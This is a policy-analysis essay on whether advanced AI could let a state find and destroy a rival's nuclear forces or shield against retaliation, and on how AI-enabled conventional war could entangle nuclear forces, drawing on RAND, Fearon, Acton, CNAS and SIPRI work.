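Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, thinks a state can instead use a lead in AI to secure its own systems before others attack them, and to plant hidden code in a rival's software to deter an attack. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he called the first-mover advantage "significant but perishable" and said this holds whether attack or defence wins out over time. His July 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*, urges the Pentagon to adopt the AI that already exists.

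Deterrence of that kind leaves the rival able to respond but afraid to. Danzig does not expect AI to end the contest over cybersecurity, and he doubts that AGI will arrive as a single, overwhelming event. He thinks AI will advance quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, which would give rivals more time to adapt than in Mitre's example.

Defenders may not adapt in time. The US National Academies, in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, expect AI to favour attackers at first, though investment could later shift the advantage to defenders. Finding and exploiting a flaw is easy to reduce to fewer steps, while defenders still have to check alerts and coordinate many teams. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges organisations to strengthen their defences within months, starting with the flaws that the newest models have revealed.

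Leaders would need much more certainty to launch a disabling strike than to defend first, because they would have to correctly identify nearly all the networks China could retaliate from, including ones it had never used.

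## Could AGI find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or shield against them?

By 2017, researchers at RAND were studying whether AI could threaten nuclear forces. In May and June of that year, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held three workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) reports that participants thought AI could seriously weaken deterrence but disagreed about how.

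The 16 people at the first workshop, many of them from RAND, looked for uses of AI that nuclear-armed states might want by working through imagined futures, including one in which China's arsenal had grown as large as America's. At the second, 19 people debated whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group disagreed because it expected most machine learning to remain easy to fool, which would let a state hide its launchers by feeding the enemy's AI misleading data. That group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one AI model makes fakes and another tries to spot them, so that the fakes keep improving. The 15 people at the last workshop, including officials from the Pentagon and the State Department, suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and communications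 instead of its AI.

Geist and Lohn mostly set superintelligence aside, saying it had only "limited relevance" to nuclear war. They reasoned that a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war, while a hostile one would have many other ways to kill everyone. This leaves out a superintelligence that obeys a government and helps it disarm a rival, which is the case that matters most for claims of AGI dominance. The participants who were reassured that AI could be fooled also thought a superintelligence would resist being fooled, so their reassurance may not apply to it.

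### How far a launcher can drive

The workshops drew on a RAND model of an attack on mobile missile launchers. Even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is must allow for its movement while the weapon is in flight. A launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, but only about 13 square kilometres after two. Roads and terrain would shrink both areas, but a shorter flight would still help the attacker a great deal.

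Geist and Lohn estimated that an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher from ten minutes away, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might work. Better AI could find the launcher and help steer the weapon, but the attacker would still have to move its forces close to the rival's territory. The rival would probably notice, and might fear that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

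The United States had already tried to use AI for this purpose in the late 1980s. Its Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment aimed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile launchers. The project relied on expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, but the AI of the time was not good enough. Geist and Lohn thought that newer methods might make such tracking possible, and that a system could frighten a rival well before it worked reliably.

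### AI for the hider

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) returns to the contest between hiders and finders. It also covers quantity against quality, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It predicts that AI will help hiders enough to preserve the "fog of war", and perhaps to thicken it.

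Their main idea is the "fog of war machine", software that plans deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how one might work. It would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and generate fake radio traffic. It might also reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. The enemy would have too many possible launchers to choose from, so a real one would not have to be invisible.

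RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), an article first published by War on the Rocks, had already challenged the common belief that better information technology always helps the side that is searching. It suggested that the side that is hiding could plant false signs of forgery in its own genuine radio signals, which would spoil the genuine examples that software needs to learn to detect fakes.

China's army already trains its soldiers to deceive AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes troops learning to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's systems. This shows that China takes the problem seriously, but it is weak evidence that the same tricks would work against an AI much more capable than those the soldiers train against.

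Other specialists worry more that nuclear forces could be found. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, warns that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons could together put mobile nuclear forces at risk.

Heitzenrater and colleagues wrote about war in general, where finding most of the enemy's tanks may be enough. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find nearly every launcher. Decoys that would save only a few tanks could therefore preserve a nuclear deterrent.

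The case for the hider is strongest if both sides have advanced AI. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks a clever hider can keep a finder with far more resources uncertain. But a finder with the only AGI might design sensors that existing decoys could not fool, or break into the rival's deception software and read which launchers were real. The weaker state could still use defences that need no software, such as inflatable launchers and crews who choose their routes by rolling dice.

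### An attack that nobody can rehearse

James Fearon makes a fuller case against a disarming strike in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. RAND has not adopted his argument as an institutional position.

He first argues that the attacker would have to destroy not only the submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, but also any hidden or deeply buried weapons that crews could load onto them. Even if an AGI analysed the sensor data superbly, the attack would still depend on the sensors and missiles working and on people carrying out thousands of separate tasks correctly. The attacker could replace the people with machines, but would then depend on even more hardware and software that could fail.

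Nobody could test a whole disarming strike beforehand. Operators of an air traffic control system can learn from its mistakes because it handles flights every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to defeat it. Its planners would have to rely on simulations, which leave things out and depend on many assumptions. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve these simulations, but doubts that the planners could tell if it had.

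The rival can also make the task harder by adding decoys and making some of its decisions at random. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a line of attack by flipping coins in private. An AGI could not predict the choice before the order went out, because it would not have detailed enough information about the coins. A launcher crew could choose its route in the same way, but a satellite might still see the launcher once it is on the road.

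If AGI made submarines easy to find at sea, a rival could move them. Fearon relays a suggestion from the researcher Andrew Lim that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. States could also hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits.

A cyberattack might avoid the need to find these weapons. Disabling a rival's nuclear command system (NC3) would only gain time, but an AGI might also damage the weapons themselves, as Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Fearon expects this damage to be temporary too, though he says a country might need a long time to replace its weapons. He suggests stricter air-gapping (physically separating systems from outside networks) as a defense.

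Air-gapping has limits. Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian facility, and a submarine at sea cannot receive orders by cable. For radio links, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, no computer can work out the message from the signal alone. An enemy could still jam the signal or steal the tables.

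Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence in disarming a state with well-protected nuclear forces. In their introduction, the editors call the obstacles he identifies "insurmountable", which is a stronger claim than his. His argument is less reassuring for a state whose forces are badly protected or whose enemy is willing to attack without high confidence of success.

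Fearon also concedes that AGI could marginally improve a first strike. If the rival changed nothing, the attacker might suffer less damage from retaliation than it would without AGI. But he expects the rival to strengthen its forces in response, which could itself be expensive and dangerous.

### What computer science can rule out

Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science guarantee that AGI could not combine sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike. Geist also thinks deception is so cheap and effective that AI will favour "those who seek to confound".

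The difficulty is deciding which observations refer to the same object. Suppose one satellite photographs 20 identical trucks in the morning and another photographs them at noon. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A computer can find the best match efficiently, without trying them all, but no known method is efficient in every case for three or more sets of observations.

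Computer scientists call such a problem NP-hard. An efficient method for solving every case of one NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems that almost all specialists believe have no such method. According to ScienceBlog, Heitzenrater and colleagues also use this argument and conclude that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. Geist co-wrote the 2026 study with six others, so it does not independently confirm his book.

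These results do not show that an AGI would fail to find the launchers, because NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and computers often solve NP-hard problems in practice. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but programmers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. The computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that much of AI relies on shortcuts for problems that would be intractable in the worst case. He adds that these shortcuts also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to solve some problems.

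Real launchers are also easier to match between photographs than abstract points. A truck cannot travel 100 kilometres between two photographs taken a minute apart, so a computer can immediately discard most of the possible matches. If satellites photographed the trucks every few seconds, each truck would barely move between photographs, and matching them would usually be simple. The attacker would not always need a launcher's exact location either, because if it narrowed the possibilities to three places, it could strike all three.

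A hider can deliberately create hard cases with decoys, tunnels and false signals. This is the best reply to the objection that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. But Geist would still need to show that a country can create hard enough cases with real vehicles on real roads, and keep doing so as the attacker adds sensors, because the general theorem does not establish this.

Missing information is a firmer limit than computing power. If a decoy and a real launcher look the same to every sensor the attacker has, no computer can use the sensor data to tell them apart. The attacker would need other evidence, such as a spy's report, stolen maintenance records or readings from a sensor that measures a vehicle's weight. The defender might then build decoys as heavy as the real launchers. Which side wins depends largely on how much each improvement costs and how long it takes to make.

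In a 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon consider more broadly what superintelligence could not do, using a framework their subtitle calls preliminary. Fearon cites the paper for limits that come from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Such limits can completely rule out some imagined powers, such as sending a signal faster than light. But finding a few hundred trucks breaks no law of physics, so this kind of argument cannot settle whether an AGI could do it.

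Most of Fearon's case against a disarming strike would hold even if combining the sensor data turned out to be easy. The attacker would still need reliable weapons and be unable to rehearse the attack.

### The odds of missing nothing

The calculation below uses a hypothetical arsenal to show how reliable an attack would have to be. It assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher and that the result against one launcher does not affect the others.

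| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 3 |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each of 100 launchers rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, its chance of destroying all of them rises from about 37 to about 90 percent. If AGI could provide that small gain in reliability, the gain would matter much more than its size suggests.

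A larger arsenal is also harder to destroy completely. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher would probably eliminate a force of 20 but would almost certainly miss at least one of 300. Fearon's argument is weakest for states with small arsenals, which gives those states a reason to build more launchers if they have time.

Real failures would be correlated. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker has misunderstood how the rival hides its launchers. If it has, it has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, and otherwise it destroys them all. Each launcher still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed overall, and one still survives on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent. In the other 10 percent of cases, about ten launchers survive.

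Correlation can therefore make complete success more likely while making failure much worse. It also limits what better weapons can achieve. Even with missiles that always hit where they were aimed, the attacker in this example would face a 10 percent chance of disaster until it discovered its mistake about where the launchers were.

Decoys also reduce the attacker's odds because its AI may mistake real launchers for decoys. In the earlier example of 100 launchers with independent failures, suppose the AI has a 1 percent chance of dismissing each real launcher as a decoy. The attacker's chance of destroying a given launcher falls from 99 to about 98 percent, and its chance of destroying all 100 falls from 37 to 13 percent.

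If the AI could not tell decoys from real launchers at all, the attacker would have to strike both. Against a rival with 100 launchers and 900 decoys, it would need 3,000 warheads, assuming three per target, which is Geist and Lohn's estimate for 475-kiloton warheads ten minutes' flight away. The New START treaty limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Even if the attacker had enough, using them would cause enormous destruction and might kill many people in neighbouring countries.

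An attacker would also have to know that its system was 99.9 percent reliable rather than 99 percent. If a system succeeds in all of *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The attacker could do some of this testing in peacetime, which weakens Fearon's objection. It could estimate the positions of 100 launchers every day for a month, then check its 3,000 guesses against better photographs. The same error might recur every day, so the guesses would not be fully independent. The test would also cover only peacetime behavior. In a crisis, the crews might follow different routes and use decoys the attacker had never seen.

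A better simulation could fill some of the gaps. The best precedent for replacing a full test with a simulation comes from the United States, which stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Its laboratories came to rely on computer models to help confirm that the weapons would work, but they had data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. The planners of a disarming strike would have no past strikes to learn from and, unlike the weapons scientists, would have to model an enemy that was trying to deceive them.

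### Attacking before the rival adapts

A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid many of these problems. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, describes a scenario in the mid-2030s in which the United States or China has a large lead in AI. The AI, which is not necessarily superintelligent, automates most of the work of designing and producing weapons, making huge numbers of satellites and interceptors affordable.

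According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when tensions rise. Most bombers are at known airfields and many submarines are in port. An attacker that struck in peacetime would need to find only a few submarines at sea and hit everything else quickly. If 100 launchers were parked in ten garrisons, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying all the launchers in each garrison, it would have about a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100. If the launchers were scattered and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, that chance would fall to about 37 percent.

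The attack would also have to arrive before the rival could launch its missiles. Pimpale says that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. The timing would favour the attacker much less if the rival had given commanders launch authority in advance. The plan would also fail if the attacker missed even one submarine at sea.

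There is some precedent for a nuclear power's forces becoming vulnerable. According to the same post, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. A secret 1983 American study suggested that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Fearon is right that states usually respond to such threats, but a state can be in danger before its response is ready.

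Submarines show how slow that response can be. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerates science, a country might not be able to modify such systems fast enough to stay ahead of new ways to defeat them. For example, if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, thirty years of ordinary progress would take three.

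The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) similarly suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with weaker AI might then struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough.

Many useful countermeasures do not require a new submarine, though. A suspicious government could send its launchers out of their garrisons, put more of its existing submarines to sea and keep some bombers in the air. Constantly moving missiles would cost money and increase the risk of an accident, but it could begin well before an enemy had built thousands of new weapons. Even Pimpale concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

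The attacker faces delays as well. Pimpale estimates that it would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Designing weapons faster would not remove the time needed for physical experiments. If a ten-year weapons programme includes two years of flight tests that nobody can shorten, even an AGI that did all the other work instantly could finish the programme at most five times faster.

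A surprise strike works best if the rival stays relaxed, but a huge, years-long programme of satellites and interceptors would give the rival good reason for alarm. The attacker might try to disguise the weapons, and pimpale suggests passing off an orbital bombardment system as a data centre in space. Rival governments would probably scrutinise any launches on that scale. An open build-up would let the attacker threaten its rival without starting a war, but would also give the rival more time to respond.

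### A shield against what survives

The scenario pimpale describes depends on missile defence, because even a very good first strike would probably miss some weapons. The United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, according to the post. If it fired four at every incoming warhead and their failures were independent, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one. It would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads and have only about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. In response, pimpale proposes thousands of cheaper interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

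Fearon describes several ways a rival could get past even a much better shield. It could use hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, or weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down. Either could change course unpredictably. The rival could also send cheap decoys with its real warheads to make the defender track and shoot at many more objects. If it feared that an AGI would take over its missiles in flight, it could program them in advance and cut off all communication after launch.

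These methods would work best in a large retaliation. A rival left with only five missiles and a damaged command system after a first strike might not be able to coordinate a complicated attack or launch many decoys. Fearon mostly argues against strikes and shields separately, but an attacker who could do both fairly well might face a much smaller retaliation than either argument alone suggests. The attacker would still have to trust a defence that had never faced a real nuclear attack.

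A missile shield would also not stop bombs that arrive by other routes. Fearon suggests that a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the shielded country and hide them in its cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 and used them to attack airfields, which shows that an enemy can get weapons past a government at war. Nuclear devices would be harder than drones to obtain, maintain and guard on foreign soil. They would deter an attack only if the other side knew about them, and revealing them would prompt an intensive search.

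Russia's Poseidon torpedo offers another way around missile defences. It uses nuclear power to carry a very large warhead across the ocean. Geist and Lohn, who call it by its earlier name, Status-6, give its maximum range as 10,000 kilometres and its top speed as 185 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it would take about 54 hours to cover the full distance. It would be too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, but it could still destroy a coastal city two days after a first strike had apparently succeeded.

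## How could AI-enabled conventional war put nuclear forces at risk?

A country's nuclear forces can come under attack in a war even if its enemy has no plan to disarm it. If the United States bombed a Chinese command post that was directing conventional missiles, it might also cut off nuclear crews who relied on that post for orders. Specialists call this conventional-nuclear entanglement, a term for any link between conventional and nuclear forces that lets a non-nuclear operation threaten the nuclear forces, or seem to.

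James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the usual reference on the subject, *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He argued that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly reach the satellites, radars and communication links that armed forces use for both nuclear and conventional war. Attacks on these systems could start a nuclear war that nobody intended. AI could increase the danger by helping armed forces find and hit many more of these targets.

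### Missiles that carry either warhead

China's truck-mounted DF-26 missile can hit targets more than 2,500 kilometres away. It reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead (Acton, Li and Zhao, *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, 2018). Pollack and LaFoy note in *China's DF-26* that China's other missiles with more than one type of warhead have public designations that distinguish the versions, but the DF-26 does not. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might destroy a nuclear-armed DF-26 that they mistook for a conventional one meant for an aircraft carrier.

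The Carnegie Endowment (2019) suggested that the greatest danger with such missiles may come from misidentifying them before launch. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) explains that a missile in flight lands soon, but uncertainty about one on the ground can last much longer, giving a government time to act on a mistake.

Governments have misjudged whether weapons were nuclear before. In 1962, the CIA spotted Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba but did not realise that some had nuclear warheads, so American invasion planners seriously underestimated the island's defences. In 1973, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt, which helped prompt a nuclear alert. In 2017, North Korea described exercises by American B-1B bombers as practice for a nuclear attack, although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994. None of these errors led to nuclear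 war, so they do not show that misidentification is likely to end in disaster.

### Shared satellites, radars and seas

The United States uses its early-warning satellites both to detect nuclear attacks and to alert regional defences to conventional missiles. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton said that Russia might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through defences in Europe, but that "from our perspective, it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

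Russian radars that watch for nuclear missiles also track objects in space, which could help Russia shoot down American satellites. The United States might destroy the radars to protect its satellites, leaving Russia less able to detect a nuclear attack.

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) calls these "incidental attacks" and gives several reasons to expect more of them. China, Russia and the United States are improving their non-nuclear weapons and developing plans to strike command systems in a conventional war. The American nuclear command system increasingly relies on equipment that also serves conventional forces, and it has fewer backups because the government cut costs after the Cold War. An attacker may not know which networks matter to nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says that the US Air Force alone owns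 more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that a "staggering" number of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise.

Cyber operations are especially easy to misread, because code that only collects information can look like code meant to destroy a system. AI agents have made break-ins easier, so a government might find more intrusions it can't explain in its command networks during a crisis.

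At sea, a navy that wanted to protect its aircraft carriers would hunt the enemy's attack submarines, which carry conventional weapons. It would use many of the same aircraft and sensors to look for submarines carrying nuclear missiles, so the enemy might not be able to tell which kind the navy was hunting. Acton and colleagues expect underwater drones to make this worse, because commanders can use them more aggressively with no crew at risk.

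Attacks on air defences raise a similar problem. An air force might destroy the radars and anti-aircraft missiles along a coast so that its bombers could reach ordinary airfields, but this would also expose any nuclear bases nearby. Officers at those bases could mistake the start of a conventional air campaign for the start of a disarming strike.

### What CNAS wrote about AI and nuclear risk

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (February 2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, applies these concerns to AI. It covers image classifiers, prediction tools, generative AI and autonomous weapons, none of which has to be AGI. The report draws together existing research for non-specialists, so it is more useful as a guide to the possible dangers than as evidence of how likely they are.

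The authors sort the dangers into three categories:

- **Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).** An AI might help to interpret warning data, for example, and report an attack that is not happening.
- **Structural elements of the nuclear balance.** These include the size and quality of each country's forces and their ability to survive an attack. A better way to track mobile missiles would change this balance.
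- **Entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks.** A drone or targeting program may have no nuclear role and still endanger nuclear forces.

The executive summary is worded cautiously and does not use the word "survivability" or say that AI will let one country disarm another. The report's press release, CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), describes the second category even more vaguely, as "broader challenges to strategic stability". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) use a very similar scheme in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, but they describe this category more directly, as "the nuclear balance and second-strike credibility". CNAS seems to share their concern. A news summary, StratNews Global's *Study Flags Perils Of Mixing AI With Nuclear Weapons*, lists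 AI-powered surveillance and tracking among the CNAS report's main risks because they could undermine traditional deterrence.

According to CNAS, the danger from any particular use of AI depends on the role humans play, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

People can catch an AI's mistakes if they have time. An officer who receives a list of possible targets can ask whether any of the launchers might be nuclear, but an autonomous weapon may fire before anyone asks. Keeping a person in charge may still help less than it seems to. In a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that people tend to accept a computer's output without checking it, especially when short of time. They also think AI is much better at predicting where a missile will land than at working out what an enemy intends.

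A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown disables or misleads the whole system. Suppose a country has two independent warning systems, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Both will give false alarms on the same day only about once in a million days. If the country uses one AI to interpret the data from both, a single error by that AI could set off both alarms.

The balance between attack and defence affects how long a government can safely wait before acting. If AI mainly helps countries destroy each other's satellites and networks, each has a reason to strike early. A government that sees something alarming has more time to find out what it means if AI mainly helps countries protect or repair those systems.

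### From a successful campaign to a nuclear crisis

These risks could combine in a war over Taiwan. Suppose China has 200 truck-mounted launchers near its coast, half with conventional missiles and half with nuclear ones, and American forces cannot tell them apart. American commanders want to destroy only the conventional launchers, to protect their bases. If their surveillance is poor, they might destroy 10 percent of all the launchers, including about 10 nuclear ones. If AI sorts through satellite images and radio signals and sends them targets within minutes, they might destroy 60 percent, including about 60 nuclear ones.

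The example probably exaggerates how thoroughly China mixes its forces. Acton writes that China appears to keep its nuclear and conventional missile brigades apart, although their deployment areas may overlap. AI might also help the Americans avoid nuclear launchers, for instance by recognising the vehicles that guard them. China could respond by disguising those vehicles, which would protect the launchers from a deliberate attack but make an accidental one more likely.

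Chinese leaders would see only the results: burning nuclear launchers, a silent radar, and a missile submarine that had failed to report. The United States would insist that it was attacking only conventional forces, but it would say the same if it were trying to disarm China. Even if Chinese leaders believed the Americans, they would have to consider what the same surveillance system could do a week later.

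China's safest response would be to disperse its remaining launchers and send more submarines to sea. American analysts would then see nuclear missiles moving during a war and might conclude that China was preparing to use them.

China might also attack the satellites that were tracking its launchers. American officials could then fear losing their chance to destroy some of China's nuclear weapons before China used them, a chance Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". He does not think the United States could take away China's or Russia's ability to retaliate. But the American government openly plans for damage-limitation operations, and leaders who do not understand how poorly these would work might feel pressure to act before the window closes.

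A government that feared losing contact with its crews could let local commanders decide when to fire. This would make retaliation more certain, but also make a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely. Delegating this decision would be a major change for China, whose leaders keep tight control of nuclear warheads. North Korea has suggested it might go further. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes the country's 2022 statement that if an attack endangers its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately".

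Finally, the losing side could use a few nuclear weapons early to frighten its enemy into stopping. Acton and colleagues think Russia might do this in extreme circumstances. Almost all Chinese analysts trust China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but foreign officials doubt it would hold if conventional attacks were destroying China's nuclear forces. The Heritage Foundation (2026) concluded from an exercise and AI simulations that a conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war, though not automatically to a larger one.

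Faster warfare could leave leaders less time to notice a misunderstanding. SIPRI considers this most dangerous for countries such as Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning. Countries that store their warheads separately from their missiles need longer to launch, so they have more time to discover a mistake.

### Would a frightened government fire first?

Kroenig and Massa reject much of this reasoning in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They argue that a government afraid of losing its nuclear weapons has many choices besides using them. It can negotiate, surrender, hide its missiles or retaliate with conventional weapons. They also argue that firing first at a country that can retaliate invites the nuclear attack the government was trying to prevent.

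Kroenig and Massa also doubt that a government would have time to panic and launch a nuclear weapon. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour will arrive six minutes after radar detects it 100 kilometres away, and few governments could identify it, reach a decision and launch that quickly. This is a good reason not to expect nuclear war over a single aircraft. It applies less to a campaign that destroys a few launchers every day for three weeks, because leaders would have plenty of time to become frightened and choose a response.

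They cite the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, in which nuclear powers used or threatened to use weapons with both conventional and nuclear roles without causing nuclear escalation. The war in Ukraine is a more direct test. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine placed more emphasis on air attacks, including drone attacks, as grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia has not used any.

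This is evidence that a government can absorb conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. But Russia still had hundreds of missiles the drones could not reach, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. China would be fighting a country with a much larger nuclear arsenal than its own. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but think smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

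Kroenig and Massa accept that putting forces on alert or delegating launch authority could plausibly increase the risk of an accident, and that a country like Russia, whose forces could survive an attack, can make credible threats of limited nuclear war. Their argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a leader would start an all-out nuclear war just to avoid losing missiles. It does much less to rule out an accidental launch or a small strike meant to end a losing war.

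Acton considers the likelihood of such escalation extremely difficult, if not impossible, to estimate. A chain of events is less likely than any one of its steps. If four steps each had a 30 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of completing the chain would be about 0.8 percent. But if completing it killed 50 million people, the average would still be about 400,000 deaths for every war that began the chain.

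### Danger without a breakthrough

Entanglement could cause a nuclear crisis with much less capable AI than a wonder weapon would require. A disarming strike must be nearly perfect, but destroying 60 percent of the enemy's missile launchers would be a great success in a conventional war. That might be enough to make the enemy fear for its nuclear forces, even if nobody intended to disarm it. Many small improvements in image analysis, drones and missile guidance could produce this result without AGI or any single invention.

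AI-enabled conventional war could put a nuclear power's forces at risk even if its opponent has no nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues warn that AI-enabled weapons could help non-nuclear countries disrupt a nuclear power's command systems. According to the Modern War Institute essay, South Korea already has a strategy of using conventional weapons against North Korea's nuclear forces. Better AI for tracking and targeting would make that strategy more threatening.

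The winner of a war in which conventional and nuclear forces are entangled could still face a frightened rival with nuclear weapons, and so lack the dominance a wonder weapon is supposed to bring. In the Taiwan example, China would have about 40 nuclear launchers left near the coast, plus any forces elsewhere.

Kroenig and Massa suggest that the weaker side might give in rather than escalate. As in Fearon's auction, that would depend on how much the weaker side valued what was at stake, and the stronger side could make real gains from its better AI. But the 40 launchers could still destroy American cities if their missiles had enough range, or American bases and allied cities if not.

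The Modern War Institute essay accepts that superintelligence might produce a wonder weapon, but expects a faster contest between hiders and finders, in which any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise. It suggests that this uncertainty could discourage a first strike but also drive an arms race, as each side prepares in case the other is ahead. It therefore advises American officials to tone down claims about AI *Wunderwaffen*.

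### Separating or hardening the systems

Governments could avoid many of these problems by keeping nuclear and conventional forces at different bases, giving them separate communications and no longer building missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. But Acton thinks nuclear-armed states are "highly unlikely" even to reconsider their reliance on weapons with ambiguous roles.

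Cost is one obstacle to separating nuclear from conventional forces, since a country would have to buy and run two sets of equipment where one now does both jobs. Acton and colleagues expect this to be a significant barrier for Russia. China may have a military reason to keep its forces mixed, because the United States may hesitate to attack conventional missiles if it fears accidentally hitting nuclear ones beside them.

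Mixed forces are also harder to destroy deliberately because, as Kroenig and Massa point out, weapons with two possible roles give an attacker more targets to hit. If China hid 100 nuclear launchers among 100 identical conventional ones, an attacker would have to destroy all 200 to be sure of eliminating the nuclear ones. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, its odds of complete success would fall from about 37 percent in the earlier example to about 13 percent. Separating the forces would therefore make an accidental attack less likely but a disarming strike easier.

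Hardening avoids this trade-off because it does not reveal which weapons are nuclear. A country could add backup satellites, protect its radio transmitters and practise restoring broken links. An enemy that had to destroy 30 satellites instead of four to blind the country would have less reason to try. CNAS recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities to improve defence and resilience and make attacks less tempting. But the equipment would cost money and take time to build, and improved non-nuclear weapons might threaten it too.

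Changing war plans can also have drawbacks. Acton gives the example of the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and relies on rapid reinforcement. In a war, the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. It could reduce the need for those strikes by stationing more troops in the region beforehand, but Russia would see that as a provocation.

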